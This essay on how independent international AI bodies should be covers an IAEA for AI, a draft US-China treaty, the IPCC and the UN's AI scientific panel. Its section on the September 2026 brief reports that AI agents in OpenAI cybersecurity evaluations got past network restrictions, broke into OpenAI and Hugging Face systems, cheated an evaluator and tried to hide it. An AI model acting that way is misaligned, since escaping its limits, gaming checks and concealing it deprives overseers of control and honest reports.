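Recent proposals describe an agency's powers in more detail than its independence. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an agency that would set standards, monitor companies and computing clusters, and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The agency would grow in stages, from cooperation among national AI safety institutes to trial inspections of data centers. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to get its model agreement on inspections.

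A negative finding by this agency would do serious harm to the country concerned, so it would matter a great deal who could overrule it. Belfield's plan, however, sets out no governing board. Belfield thinks the agency's most likely members are the United States and its allies, without China. Such a group might agree on instructions fairly easily, but its inspectors could not reassure the United States about Chinese data centers or China about American ones.

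The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted a treaty built around that pair. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, so the treaty aims to stop anyone from building it. The draft, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. A technical body would review the code and data, and could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities.

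The technical body would have broad powers but little independence. An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would appoint its director, could recall the director at any time, and would set its budget. Either country could veto its decisions. The inspectors who approve a training run would represent the two governments, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. The Council, not the technical body, would decide whether a state had broken the treaty.

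This is because, under the draft, the rivals would not have to trust an independent agent. Each would check the other with its own inspectors and intelligence services. That could work for the two governments on the Council, but other countries would have to accept the same limits without a vote.

A veto's effect depends on what happens when the Council cannot agree. A medium-sized training run cannot start without approval from both sides, so a veto there keeps the limit tight. A challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected secret site) also needs consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a Council member whose territory is under suspicion. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Nevada, and China could block one in Xinjiang. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless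 three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes to stop it. Copying that default would give an AI inspectorate much more independence without adding to its powers. The rule would need adapting for a council of two, for example by letting an inspection proceed unless both members objected.

Deadlock would also block lasting changes to the training limits. The director could tighten them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for four years would permit models that would have needed 81 times as much computing when the limit was set. The draft tries to prevent this by banning the research behind such gains, but that ban is probably harder to verify than a count of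 chips.

### When credible findings are not enough

The main obstacle may be enforcement rather than independence. Akash Wasil, writing in Lawfare, examines the IAEA model through the cases of Iran, Syria and Russia. In 2011 the IAEA's Board found that Syria had secretly built a nuclear reactor and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. Russia seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in 2022 and stayed there after the Board called on it to leave. Iran's case reached the Security Council in 2006, but the dispute continued despite sanctions and a negotiated deal.

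On June 12, 2025, the IAEA Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage (2025) concludes that a similar agency for AI would not be enough to prevent international crises.

More independence would not obviously have changed any of these outcomes. The inspectors had already reported what they found, but the governments disagreed about what to do. A higher enforcement score might not have helped much either, since an agency with the legal right to impose sanctions on Russia would still need other countries to carry them out.

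Brundage replies that an agency can be necessary even if it is not sufficient. Someone has to know where the largest data centers are and whether their chips are going missing. Without inspectors, each government would have to rely on its own intelligence about its rivals, and few others would have reason to believe its claims. A credible report can remove one excuse for inaction and clear a country that a rival has wrongly accused, though it cannot make governments act. To serve these purposes, the agency must be independent in monitoring and in judging the evidence, but it does not need to punish anyone.

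An AI inspectorate would also have less time to act. The Board made its finding about the Syrian reactor four years after Israel destroyed it in 2007. Belfield notes that the most capable AI systems take months to train, so an AI inspectorate that worked at the Board's pace would report on models long after they were finished. This is a strong argument for letting inspectors open special investigations on their own authority, even if member states make every decision about what to do with the results.

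## How independent should a scientific panel on AI be?

An inspector can leak secrets or wrongly accuse a country, but a scientific panel that ignores its principals can do little worse than publish a bad report. States therefore have less to fear from an independent panel than from an independent inspectorate. They also have more to lose by controlling it, for the following reasons:

1. Governments can get private advice from their own experts. They create an international panel because they want findings that other governments and the public will also believe.
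2. Most readers cannot check the findings, so they judge them partly by who was able to change them.
3. Many governments have a stake in the findings. One that hosts large AI companies may prefer mild conclusions about risk, for example.
4. Readers will discount a report that an interested government could have changed, whether or not it did.

If these premises hold, visible government control makes a panel less useful even if governments never exercise it. The fourth premise is the weakest. It is plausible when one government, or a group of allies, can edit the text. But when rivals must all agree to a sentence, their approval may make it more believable, because any of them could have removed it. The drawback is that readers never see the sentences that governments removed.

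There is also a case for involving governments more. Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a panel cut off from governments can produce findings that policymakers consider irrelevant. Governments are more likely to use a report that answers their own questions, and they cannot easily disown a text they approved.

### How the IPCC divides control

In the IPCC, governments help define the questions and review the drafts, while scientists assess the evidence and write the chapters. Governments then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line and by consensus, with scientists present. They accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them. Because the summary has to be consistent with the chapters, governments can soften or remove a finding but cannot easily insert one that the evidence does not support.

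Katharine Mach and colleagues found in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016) that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer, by 17 to 53 percent in recent assessments. But politically sensitive passages shrank when governments could not agree on them. In April 2014, for instance, governments could not agree on figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, so the figures were cut from the summary but stayed in the full report.

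Mach and colleagues also followed one summary through every stage. Most of the changes came before the approval meeting, when the scientists revised their draft for clarity and rigor after governments had reviewed it. Changes at the meeting had more to do with policy relevance, examples and nuances of judgment. This suggests that a panel could get much of the benefit of government review from written comments alone, without giving any government a veto. But the study followed only one summary, and the scientists who wrote it knew they would soon need every government's consent. Several of the study's researchers had also worked for the IPCC.

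The process is also slow. According to Oweke, an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. An AI panel on that schedule would describe systems that were no longer in use.

### The UN's panel on AI

The United Nations divided control differently when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Panel must produce one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and can also produce shorter thematic briefs. Its mandate excludes military AI.

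The UN Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends forty people for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees are ineligible. The first call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it. Ukraine, which abstained, was concerned about a conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated.

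Candidates for the UN Scientific Panel on AI must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. However, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel's first report contained no declarations by individual members. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them.

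The Panel relies on existing UN resources and on voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The first report named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as funders, but Tucker and colleagues found no amounts or conditions. They stress that this is not evidence of capture.

The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, which includes staff from two other UN agencies. Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to entrust the secretariat to that office and wanted to draw on expertise from across the UN. In principal-agent terms, this arrangement looks more like discretion than slippage, because the resolution called for the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate" support and left the details open.

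The Panel also has to write its own rules of procedure, whereas a plenary of member states sets the IPCC's. The Assembly's main controls are that it appoints the Panel's members and can reconsider the Panel's terms of reference in 2027. In between, the co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and listen to governments' views.

### The dispute over government influence

Developing countries had wanted something closer to the IPCC. In March 2025 the Group of 77 (2025), their negotiating bloc, proposed a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and working groups staffed by independent scientists. Oweke, who represented the bloc in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that Global North countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

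Successive drafts moved government influence away from the Panel's work and into the choice of its members:

- The first draft paired twenty experts, chosen by the Secretary-General, with a forty-member advisory committee elected by the Assembly, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.
- In May, a revised draft replaced this with a single panel of forty. A committee would appoint them, and states would elect half of that committee (CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*).
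- The UN General Assembly's second revision gave the Secretary-General the job of recommending members, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees. It only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest.
- By July, the UN General Assembly's fourth revision had made disclosure compulsory but dropped the reference to governments' nominees. The final text restored it.

Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that in June the Group of 77 still could not support the draft. The restored clause may have been one of the concessions made to win the group's consent, although the drafts do not show who requested which changes.

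A government with its own AI safety institute has other sources of information, so it can accept a panel it does not control. A government with few experts of its own will depend more on the Panel, and has more reason to want a say in which questions it studies.

Negotiators agreed much more readily that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. But Oweke notes that four of the Panel's forty members hold their main jobs at American technology companies. Ahmed (2026) alleges in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel also has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

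### The September 2026 brief

The Panel's first thematic brief shows how this independence works in practice. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Panel published its assessment of these incidents on September 21, as world leaders gathered in New York.

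The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chose the subject of its brief itself, as the resolution allows, and no government had to approve the text. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". According to the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief gives no probability for a severe loss of control and reviews policy options without recommending any.

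The governments' response is harder to assess. Two days later the Panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, addressed a Security Council meeting on AI. Xinhua reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, while France called for common rules within the UN. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

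None of this shows that the brief changed anyone's mind. That lack of evidence fits the prediction that governments ignore findings they had no part in producing, but the United States had opposed the Panel from the start and might also have ignored a text that governments had approved. Under the IPCC's rule, the United States or Russia could have delayed the brief, so governments might not have had it in September.

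The Panel is independent of governments, but its choice of subject still drew complaints. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the Panel picked this incident and treated it mainly as a problem with the model. They see it as a familiar failure of security and corporate oversight, and consider legal liability a well-tested remedy. The Panel partly agreed, since its press release gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But it considered the agents' behavior more serious, and it did not have to justify that ranking to anyone.

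### An adviser with its own preferences

A panel free from government control may still have its own preferences. Its members might care more about preventing an AI disaster than about the cost of prevention, which they would not have to pay. In *International Organizations as Policy Advisors*, Fang and Stone (2012) use game theory to ask when a government should believe such an adviser.

The model has three players: an international organization, a government and a domestic expert. There is either a crisis (θ = 1) or no crisis (θ = 0), with equal probability. The organization receives a private signal that is correct with probability α > ½. It then publicly reports whether there is a crisis, but its report need not match its signal. The government then chooses a policy x between 0 (no change) and 1 (a full response), or lets the expert choose it. The expert's signal is correct with probability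 β > α.

The organization wants the policy, x, to fit the facts, θ, so its payoff is −|x − θ|. The government wants this too but loses k for each unit of policy change, so its payoff is −|x − θ| − kx.

Suppose the expert has the same preferences as the organization. The organization then always wants the expert to decide, because the expert knows more and will not hold back to save the government money. If k is low, the government lets the expert decide whatever the organization reports, and if k is high, it never does. Between these extremes, a warning would change the government's decision if the government believed it. But the organization would then have a reason to warn even when its signal showed no crisis, so the government ignores its warnings. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, this happens when k is between about 0.59 and 0.91. (The lower figure follows from the payoffs above. The formula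 printed in the paper seems to omit a factor of two.)

Warnings become believable if the expert is likely enough to be a committed reformer, who would choose the full response regardless of the evidence. A false alarm could then cause an overreaction that the organization does not want either, so it warns only when its signal indicates a crisis. With the same numbers, the organization does better by being honest once the probability that the expert is such a reformer exceeds one third. An expert who might be biased towards the status quo doesn't have this effect, because the organization loses nothing by raising a false alarm.

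Fang and Stone conclude that international organizations are most credible when they are moderate compared with the alternatives in domestic politics. Their example is the 2003 SARS outbreak, when China's leaders at first resisted the World Health Organization's warnings, then accepted them in April and replaced the health minister. In Fang and Stone's interpretation, the warnings were credible partly because acting on them would empower Chinese health experts whom the leadership considered radical, a risk the WHO would not have taken lightly. But travel to China had also fallen sharply, and a Chinese doctor had publicly challenged the official figures. These pressures could also explain the reversal, so the case is weak evidence for their model.

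Fang and Stone do not discuss AI panels, but their model suggests choosing members who would regret a false alarm. If everyone on the panel is known to favor strict regulation whatever the evidence, governments learn very little from a warning. They would learn more if some of the members who signed it had previously doubted that AI posed catastrophic risks.

What members say outside the panel can also affect how much governments trust it. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio called at the Security Council for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that he also called for the licensing of frontier AI. Bengio may well be right, but a skeptical government now has a reason to discount the Panel's warnings.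 In a country where influential experts want to ban advanced AI, licensing would be the moderate position, and the model would predict more trust in the Panel.

The problem is probably milder for a real panel than for the organization in the model. The UN Panel mostly assesses published research, so governments can check some of its claims.

### Which controls should states keep?

State influence over the Panel does the least damage when states choose the members, because no one knows the findings yet. The Assembly votes on a complete list, which is a good arrangement because it stops one government from vetoing an individual scientist. But all forty terms end in February 2029, which would let the Assembly replace the entire Panel after an unpopular report. Staggered terms would prevent this, and making them non-renewable would give members less reason to please governments. The resolution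 already permits outside experts to advise the Panel, so current employees of AI developers could do that instead of serving as members, though the Panel would lose some inside knowledge of how companies work.

Governments could propose subjects for the agenda, while the Panel decides what to include and publishes its reasons. Developing countries would get part of the link they asked for, and critics could see why the Panel chose one incident over another.

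Governments should be able to comment on drafts of the annual report, but not to approve them. The IPCC study suggests that review before the meeting accounts for many of the improvements, and publishing the comments with the scientists' replies would expose any political pressure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting a council review the annual report and add footnotes. Limiting the council to footnotes would let a government record its disagreement without removing the finding. Urgent briefs could skip government comments but would still need review by outside scientists. If states later negotiate binding limits on AI, they could approve a separate summary for those negotiations line by line.

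Funding should come from a common pool, as Tucker and colleagues recommend, so that no donor can pay for a particular report. The WHO's experience with earmarked money supports this. The Panel should publish the amount and conditions of every contribution, and refuse money from AI developers. Compulsory UN dues would be steadier than donations, but the United States, the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget, could then withhold payment to put pressure on a Panel that it opposes.
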